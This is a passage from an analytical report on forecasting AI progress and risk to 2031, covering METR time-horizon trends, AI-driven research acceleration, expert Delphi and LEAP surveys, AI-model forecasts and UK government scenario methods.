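| 89 days | From 2024, measured in January 2026 | 1.5 million-fold | 30,000 working years | 1.4 years |

The four answers differ by a factor of more than 2,000, even though all of them come from one organisation's measurements of the same kind of task. Even for the 131-day figure alone, METR's confidence interval of 107 to 161 days gives a range of 52 to 2,700 working years. METR also rounds 196 days (about six and a half months) to seven months, and using the rounded figure would lower the growth from 640-fold to 380-fold.

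The starting horizon affects the result much less than the doubling time does. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from 12 hours would divide every horizon in the table by 3.3, a difference of less than two doublings. After five years, a 12-hour horizon reaches 2.3 working years if it doubles every seven months, and about 1,000 working years if it doubles every 105 days.

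A time horizon no longer has a clear meaning past the length of a career, or about 80,000 hours. A horizon of 2,100 working years is well past that point, and it would not mean that an AI could work alone for 2,100 years. METR counts only tasks that can't be split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. Nobody has ever done a task of that kind that takes one person 2,100 years, so METR could not time it or find out whether an AI succeeds half the time.

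The last column of the table is more useful to a planner because its estimates differ by only about 20 months. At the four rates, AI reaches a one-year horizon between about 1.4 and 3.0 years from now. If the trend continues at close to these rates, task length will stop being the main obstacle for AI on well-specified software work well within the five-year window. A ministry can plan for that without deciding whether the horizon in five years will be closer to 13 years or 30,000 years.

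### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR also examined whether progress inside one company was speeding up in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which leaves outsiders mainly with the benchmark figures.

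METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen on AECI, its version of the Epoch index, before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the rate had about doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

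Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding newer unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who extends a trend using only public models may therefore notice a change of speed months late.

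METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 in a 1.9-fold speedup is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI research assistants with that. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but their improvement sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Both companies may have had the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning at different times. This would also help explain why the figure falls to 1.4 when OpenAI's earlier speed-up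 is included in the comparison.

A one-off gain would leave the trend steeper but steady, whereas help from AI should grow as AI improves and so keep steepening it. The public data can't yet separate these two explanations, because a year of scores from one company contains few independent points. METR has also begun to measure the help directly. In the pilot for its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Both groups had AI, so this measures only the gain from a newer model, and only on one task whose result can be checked by timing the program.

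### When AI speeds up AI research

All the rows in the table assume a fixed doubling time, but the five-year projections would change greatly if each doubling took even slightly more or less time than the last. Doubling times could shorten if AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more, or lengthen if good ideas get harder to find or chips run short.

Suppose the horizon starts at 40 hours and the next doubling takes 3.6 months.

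| Each doubling takes | Horizon after five years |
|---|---|
| 10 percent longer than the one before | 25 working years |
| The same time | 2,100 working years |
| 10 percent less time than the one before | No finite answer |

In the bottom row, the doubling times are 3.6 months, 3.24, 2.92 and so on. Their total never passes 36 months, however many are added, so the formula gives an infinite horizon after three years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so this result means only that the formula stops working before the five years are over, and that factors it leaves out would determine what happens next.

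Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help researchers would need from AI to double the pace of progress. If efficiency gains supply a share *s* of the growth in effective compute and new chips supply the rest, efficiency has to improve (1 + *s*)/*s* times as fast to double that growth while the supply of chips grows as before. That is about 2.7 times as fast if *s* is 0.6, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

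Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much research labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, but an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them.

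The same reasoning implies a limit on what AI labour can do. Under Cotra's assumptions, a hundred times as much labour with the same compute for experiments would produce discoveries only ten times as fast. The number of human staff also grows slowly, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Whether AI can speed up discovery further depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which nobody has measured well at these speeds.

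In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extended several trends to estimate when AI could replace a company's entire research staff. Their full model, which includes feedback, gave a median of February 2027 when they restricted it to runs that matched METR's finding. When they instead extended the gains that Anthropic's staff reported, they got mid-2028. These dates are fairly close, but the methods share much of their evidence, including METR's report and Anthropic's own data, so several of the estimates would be too early if the acceleration turns out to be a one-off gain.

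### Compute, energy, data and money

The largest AI companies have been growing partly by taking a bigger share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that together they probably still use less than half the world's AI compute, but could use a much larger share within a few years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as factories produce chips.

Suppose they hold 40 percent of the world's compute now and triple their compute each year while the world total doubles. They would hold all of it after about two years and three months. After that, their compute could only double each year, so it would grow about 80-fold over the five years instead of 243-fold. Better algorithms could make up for some of this, but researchers also need compute to find and test them.

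Spending faces a similar limit. According to Epoch AI, investment in AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. If it doubled every year for five years, it would reach $32 trillion, roughly the yearly output of the United States. Revenue has helped pay for the growth so far. Todd estimates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He also found that the price of renting computing power, which had usually fallen by about 30 percent a year, rose by 30 percent in four months. This suggests demand was already growing faster than supply.

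A shortage of electricity can delay growth even when a company has the money and the chips, because building power stations and grid connections can take years. This delay is easier to foresee than a shortage of research ideas, since grid operators know years ahead which projects they have approved.

A shortage of training data may limit some abilities more than others. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. A computer can quickly check a program or a proof, but a company may need years to learn whether a research direction was a good one. Developers can't easily produce many practice examples for tasks with such slow feedback, so progress on these tasks may be slower than the trend METR has measured for software.

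*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the next year. But power stations, chip supply and finance matter more in years three to five. Projecting a constant 3.6-month doubling time until 2031 assumes that companies overcome all these limits on time, or that efficiency improves fast enough to compensate.

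### From test tasks to real work and harm

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with a clear goal and automatic scoring, whereas real work involves colleagues, unwritten rules and changing goals. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) describes a comparison in which human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions. The times on METR's scale also correspond to how long a new employee or freelancer would need, and someone who already knew the project would be faster.

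Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff found none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

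OpenAI and Google have published data on how long a task their models can complete 80 percent of the time in the companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that METR's method would give the same models time horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Converting index scores to horizons adds uncertainty to these estimates, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

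A constant 33-fold gap would delay the trend without changing its slope. The gap equals about five doublings, or 18 months at the latest rate, so the time horizon on real work in late 2031 would match the benchmark horizon in mid-2030. This is consistent with METR's finding that horizons in other fields start at different levels but grow at similar rates. Naam, however, thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If so, the horizon on real work doubles more slowly than the benchmark horizon, and no fixed delay can correct the projection. Four months of data from one company can't establish a five-year rate, but they are a good reason to collect more.

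The token limits that make AI look weaker in tests also make its progress look slower, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The errors from tight token limits and from unrealistically tidy tasks don't cancel out, because they affect different measurements.

Harm doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to capability. In the earlier example of gangs sending false invoices, AI raised the chance of convincing a victim to 15 percent. An AI that convinced everyone would raise it to 100 percent and multiply the loss by less than seven, even if its task horizon had grown 100,000-fold. But the number of gangs and attempts has no such limit, and cheaper AI could raise both. An assessor has to estimate each factor separately, along with how much banks and police would respond over five years.

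### How past extrapolations have done

In January 2026 the long-run trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for faster recent growth and gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. By November GPT-6 Astra had reached about 40 hours, at the top of her range and twice what the trend implied. The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

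METR's 2025 paper can be checked against 21 months of later results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Doubling every 196 days would have brought the best models to about 9 hours in November 2026, less than a quarter of the actual figure. METR had also suggested in the paper that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. Doubling every four months gives 37 hours, very close to the actual figure, but every three months gives 120 and every five gives 18.

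A straight-line forecast of the capability index would also have been too low. The index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, so someone extending the earlier trend in spring 2024 would have predicted about half of the later gain.

Forecasters who expected faster change haven't always done better. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that one curve in the AI 2027 scenario put the 80 percent horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 1 hour early the next year. But the modelling group behind that scenario underestimated acceleration. Less than three months before November 2026, even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by that month. Lifland and colleagues later inferred a 1.7 times speedup from METR's report.

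Five-year forecasts of the task horizon can't be tested until 2030, because METR introduced the measure only in 2025. METR's trend line starts with GPT-2 in 2019, at a horizon of 2 seconds, but METR fitted the line after it had the results, so a good fit to those years doesn't show that anyone could have predicted them.

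## Expert panels, surveys and forecasting tournaments

Extending a trend may suggest what AI will be able to do in 2031, but it can't produce the probability of a catastrophe. Assessors who want that probability usually ask specialists in AI risk or superforecasters. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments but may know much less about AI than the specialists do. Estimates from the two groups for the years to about 2030 range from well under 1 percent to more than 20 percent, partly because the surveys asked about different events.

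### A Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) describes a Delphi study that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran in late 2025. The 272 participants, from 37 countries, had each worked on AI risk for at least two years or made at least three substantial contributions to research on it. They rated the 24 kinds of risk in the AI Risk Repository, but each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so transparency had 163 qualified raters and environmental harm had only 34.

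In September, the experts gave their ratings and could add reasons. In October and again in November, they saw charts of the whole panel's answers and one another's comments, and could revise their ratings. The comments were anonymous so that well-known experts would not sway the rest. In all, 214 people completed the three rounds.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each was between 2025 and 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks (business as usual), and once assuming that they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them (pragmatic mitigations). Saeri and colleagues kept these descriptions short to avoid steering the answers, so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

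The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No more than minor violations |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
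| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

According to MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, the experts had to use the highest level if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, so a risk counted as catastrophic if it reached the bottom row in any of the ten columns. The financial column has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Catastrophe originally started at $10 billion, but people who tested the survey found this too low because some risks already cost more than that every year.

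Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. These are the five with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
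| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

The experts thought mitigations would reduce every risk, but they still put five above 10 percent. Three of these are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). No estimate fell below 5 percent. Estimates for the largest risks fell furthest, which may mean that these risks are easier to reduce, or only that their estimates had more room to fall.

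The panel also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. It considered AI users and the people affected by AI decisions, such as customers and employees, the most vulnerable, and companies that supply computing power and data the least. It held the developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments, regulators and standards bodies, most responsible for dealing with the risks. Of 14 sectors, it considered information, finance and national security the most exposed.

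Not all the experts agreed about responsibility. One argued that if the law blamed manufacturers for knife crime, they would sell only blunt knives, and that users of a general-purpose technology should be held responsible for what they do with it. Another compared AI developers to social media platforms, which can stop misinformation more effectively than individual users. Saeri and colleagues regard this as mainly a disagreement about values, which better data would not settle.

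### What eighteen risks add up to

A 10 percent chance over five years is about 2.1 percent a year. If eighteen risks each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 10 percent if they are all routes to the same catastrophe and 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they are independent. The Delphi study can't narrow this range much, because nobody asked the experts for a combined probability. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer that the combined probability is high, since the catastrophes are probably correlated.

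The lower end of the range is really 21.5 percent, because the combined chance can't be smaller than the chance of the most likely risk. But the higher figures probably count many of the same disasters more than once. For example, if terrorists used a new AI model to design a virus that killed two million people, an expert could count this under weapons or dangerous capabilities. It could also count under competitive races if the developer had rushed the model out to beat a competitor, and under governance failure if regulators had no power to stop the release.

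### LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on the ninth wave, from May and June 2026. The survey included a question on the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the world's population dies within five years.

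Forecasters answered for two scenarios, slow and rapid progress. The median expert answered that AI in 2030 would be a capable assistant to human workers if progress is slow, and would be able to match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks if progress is rapid.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

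The institute summarises the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything on this scale could happen.

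LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. Forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that it would come by 2035. They also gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. The context suggests that this figure is conditional too, which would make the experts' overall chance by 2031 about 16 percent (62 percent times one quarter) rather than 25 percent. The 16 percent is approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

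These forecasts depend on the exact wording of the questions. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

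The institute reported that experts gave slow progress a 28 percent chance, but the survey had asked which of three scenarios would match reality best. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that a scenario can be the best match without coming true, and the institute agreed to correct the wording in its report.

### Forecasts made by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began putting similar questions to AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median forecast of four leading models. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The process runs every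 week, so the forecasts can change with the news.

| AI-caused catastrophe by | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models were more pessimistic than the experts, but the models' estimates differed. Opus 5 put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1.5 percent, and GPT-6 Astra put it at 7.5 percent. The other two must have averaged 6 percent, so Opus 5 was the outlier. The models also forecast that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 176 by March 2027, ten points above GPT-6 Astra's score. When each model assumed a score at the top quarter of its own range, its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42.

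AI models have become good at ordinary forecasting questions. The institute reports that one matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026. In a separate contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point difference could easily be due to chance. But Wilson (2026) also notes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four of the professionals each did better than every individual bot.

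AIRO's and LEAP's figures for 2030 are close, but the two sources are not fully independent. The AI models learned from human writing about AI risk, and they can find LEAP's published forecasts when they search the web. Any belief the models pick up from the two companies' training could also affect all four forecasts.

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates for the next five years are easier to compare next to the events they describe.

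| Source | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | Dangerous capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, $100 billion of losses or an equally severe harm of another kind | 2030 | 21.5% |
| LEAP experts | An AI-driven event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | 2031 | About 16% |
| AIRO | AI causes a catastrophe that kills 10 percent of people | 2030 | 0.47% |
| LEAP experts | AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people | 2030 | 0.3% |

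It makes sense that the bottom two figures are far lower than the Delphi study's, because ten percent of the world's population is about 800 million people. The top two are harder to reconcile with the Delphi study. Any event that kills a million people also meets LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths, and the financial threshold is the same in both. LEAP's event should therefore be more likely, yet the Delphi experts gave a higher probability to a single one of their 24 risks.

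The Delphi scale includes intangible harms, which LEAP's question leaves out. The Delphi study gives false information a 12.8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. It is hard to see how AI's accidental mistakes would kill a million people by 2030, but easier to see how they could cause the "global breakdown of truth and trust" listed in another column of the scale. LEAP has a separate question about political harm. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25 percent chance that at least two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. A government can act more easily on that figure than on one that combines deaths, lost money and lost trust.

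Some Delphi experts may also have added up small losses over five years, whereas LEAP asked about a single event. One expert wrote that it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, which counts as a catastrophe on the Delphi scale. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years of losses at that rate would also pass the threshold, although AI is involved in only part of that crime. An expert who added up losses this way could give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting anything much worse than today.

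The thresholds also imply very different values for a human life. The Delphi scale treats $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. LEAP's smaller event equates the same sum with 50 deaths, or $2 billion per death. AIRO's forecasts of smaller incidents use $220 billion or 100,000 deaths, which implies $2.2 million per death. An event can therefore qualify as a catastrophe on the Delphi scale far more easily through financial losses than through deaths.

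The two also differ in how they average forecasts. The Delphi study reports means, while LEAP reports medians. If seven experts say 2 percent and three say 40 percent, the mean is 13.4 percent but the median is 2 percent. This probably matters a good deal here, because Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the likelihood of the catastrophic outcomes. LEAP's experts disagree too. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

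The choice of participants may have raised the Delphi figures further. The researchers invited 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey, and also recruited through professional networks and a public form where people could volunteer. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. Participants also rated only risks in their own specialities, and someone who has spent years studying a danger may overestimate it. When all the experts could pick their top three from all 24 risks, no risk was picked by more than 27 percent of them.

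Superforecasters usually give much lower estimates of catastrophic risk than experts do. 80,000 Hours discusses this gap with the institute's research director in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. But superforecasters gave LEAP's smaller event a higher probability than the experts did.

### How five answer boxes can raise an estimate

The Delphi study's answer format may also have affected its results. Fox and Clemen (2005) found in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that people who divide probability among several boxes tend to start from an even split and adjust too little. With five boxes, an even split puts 20 percent in each, including the one for catastrophe.

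*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such answers as a mixture of the evidence and an even split. In a simple version, the reported probability is

*P* = (1 − *w*) × *b* + *w*/*n*

where *b* is the probability that the evidence supports, *n* is the number of boxes and *w* is the weight on the even split. Suppose the evidence supports a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. If *w* is 0.2, an expert reports 4.8 percent. If *w* is 0.5, the answer is 10.5 percent, which is enough to put the risk among the eighteen.

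The boxes' boundaries also affect the answers. If the researchers had split the catastrophe box in two, say at 100 million deaths, the expert with a *w* of 0.5 would put about 17 percent into the two boxes together, even though the risk was the same. Researchers could measure this effect by giving half of a panel the extra box.

Nobody knows the true value of *w* for the Delphi experts. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, which repeated an influential 2003 study of the bias, found it again in most of the tasks, but the effects were weaker and some tasks gave no consistent support. The bias also can't explain all of the experts' answers. A pull towards 20 percent can't lift an average above 20 percent, so some experts must have believed in a higher figure for the two most likely risks. The five most severe risks also scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5 for severity,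 above the average of 3.0 that an even split would give.

Vasco Grilo raised a different doubt in a comment on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026). He asked how much the experts' answers would change if the questions covered every cause and not only AI. If they barely changed, the experts might just be associating AI with existing dangers because companies are building it into almost everything.

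Unlike the Delphi study, LEAP includes such a comparison. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 10 percent chance of one caused by AI. The median share of the total risk that experts attribute to AI is 67 percent if progress is rapid and about 30 percent if it is slow. Grilo's suspicion therefore seems wrong for LEAP's experts, at least for the largest disasters, but it may be right about the Delphi study's more familiar risks, such as fraud.

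### How well forecasters predicted AI progress

Forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked within a few years, and most of the recent ones were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own as a member of LEAP, with about 18 months of results.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
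| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 percent task time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

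Todd had expected faster progress than most forecasters on the first two questions, and AI still advanced faster than he predicted. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months generally took six to 18 months.

Even short-range forecasts went out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest measured 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5. METR published a result for a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, before the survey closed.

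Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by a steady number of points. Low scores come closer to rising by a steady multiple, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent.

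The errors are weaker evidence of a general bias than one might expect from their number. Todd chose the questions, and all of them depend on how fast AI progressed over the same months. Most of the errors could have a single cause, which is that forecasters did not expect the fast trend to continue. If progress had been slow that year, the same forecasters might have looked too optimistic.

The biggest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, for one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In an earlier survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), 2,778 researchers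 expected AI to advance quickly in other areas, and their combined forecasts gave several milestones at least a 50 percent chance of happening by 2028.

LEAP's experts came closer on mathematics. In the 2025 working paper by Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. At a constant rate over 15 years, that is about 6 percent a year. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Events with a 7 percent chance sometimes happen, so this result alone doesn't prove that either forecast was badly calibrated. But together with the other results, it suggests that forecasters were too cautious.

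Forecasters greatly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow, but they predicted its wider effects better. Most expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none.

### A biological threshold that AI had already passed

The institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, shows how a mistake about AI capabilities can affect a risk estimate. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic that kills 100,000. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

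Tests showed that AI had already matched the virologists, which participants had expected to take years. By the experts' own reasoning, the higher estimate they had given for a hypothetical future therefore applied to the present. Using that estimate instead of the lower one raises the chance of such an epidemic over five years from about 1.5 percent to 7.3 percent.

Conditional questions made this error easy to correct. Someone who had asked only for the overall risk would not have known how much of the experts' answer depended on a mistaken belief about AI, and would have had to survey them again. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also reports that participants expected two measures together, one of them screening customers and their orders for suspicious requests, to bring the risk back close to its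 baseline, even if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus.

The test results show that the condition had come true, but they do not confirm the experts' estimate of a 1.5 percent annual risk. The experts could also be wrong about how much a model that passes a troubleshooting test would help someone cause an epidemic.

### Whether good capability forecasts mean good risk forecasts

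Forecasters who underestimate AI progress may also underestimate the danger, if they are right that faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose an expert sees a 20 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030 and an 80 percent chance of slow progress. LEAP's median answers for each scenario then imply about a 0.26 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people by 2030. If the expert raises the chance of rapid progress to 60 percent, the risk becomes 0.63 percent.

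That is more than double, but even certainty about rapid progress would raise the risk only to 1 percent. To reach 10 percent, the expert would also have to change their mind about how AI causes harm. The economic forecasts are a reason for caution, because people who expected faster AI progress to have large effects on GDP by now would have been wrong. A catastrophe could be different, since it might take only one attacker or one failed system, whereas GDP depends on how millions of companies use AI.

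Superforecasters' records can't settle the question either. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that accuracy on common events doesn't necessarily carry over to rare ones. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk chose its superforecasters for their accuracy over short time horizons.

Even for smaller disasters, forecasters need a very long time to build a track record. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.3 percent a year and another at 1.5 percent, and a government considers them equally credible. After ten years without an epidemic, it should consider the first forecaster only slightly more credible, at 53 percent to 47. An epidemic in that time would be much stronger evidence for the second, but the government needs the forecast before an epidemic happens.

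Researchers can score forecasts of more common harms much sooner. LEAP's median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. LEAP also has estimates for 2026 and 2028. A forecaster who accurately predicts both AI's abilities and these losses will have shown some understanding of how those abilities lead to harm, at least for fraud and hacking.

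## Scenarios and simulation exercises

Scenario writers describe a whole possible future, such as one in which AI improves quickly but only two companies control it. Unlike forecasters, who estimate how likely a particular event is by a particular date, they usually don't assign a probability. Planners then ask whether their plans would work in that future. For example, a health ministry can check whether its training programme for radiologists would still make sense if AI read most scans by 2030, without first agreeing on how likely that is.

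### How the British government built its scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises the British government, quickly wrote the five scenarios in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and published them in April 2025. The successor, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), came out in June 2026 and describes how the office chose the original five.

The office consulted more than 70 experts and began by identifying five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that will strongly affect the future of AI but that nobody can predict with confidence. They were what AI can do, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries compete or cooperate over it. For each uncertainty, the office wrote down two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations.

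Some of these combinations make little sense. For instance, organisations are unlikely to hand most of their work to AI that can't do much. The office compared every outcome with every other and removed the implausible or contradictory combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. They did not vote on likelihood, so giving each of the five a 20 percent chance would be a mistake.

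The 2026 edition makes job displacement a sixth uncertainty, because the older edition mixed up how widely people use AI with its effect on employment. The office rewrote four of the old scenarios and added one. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
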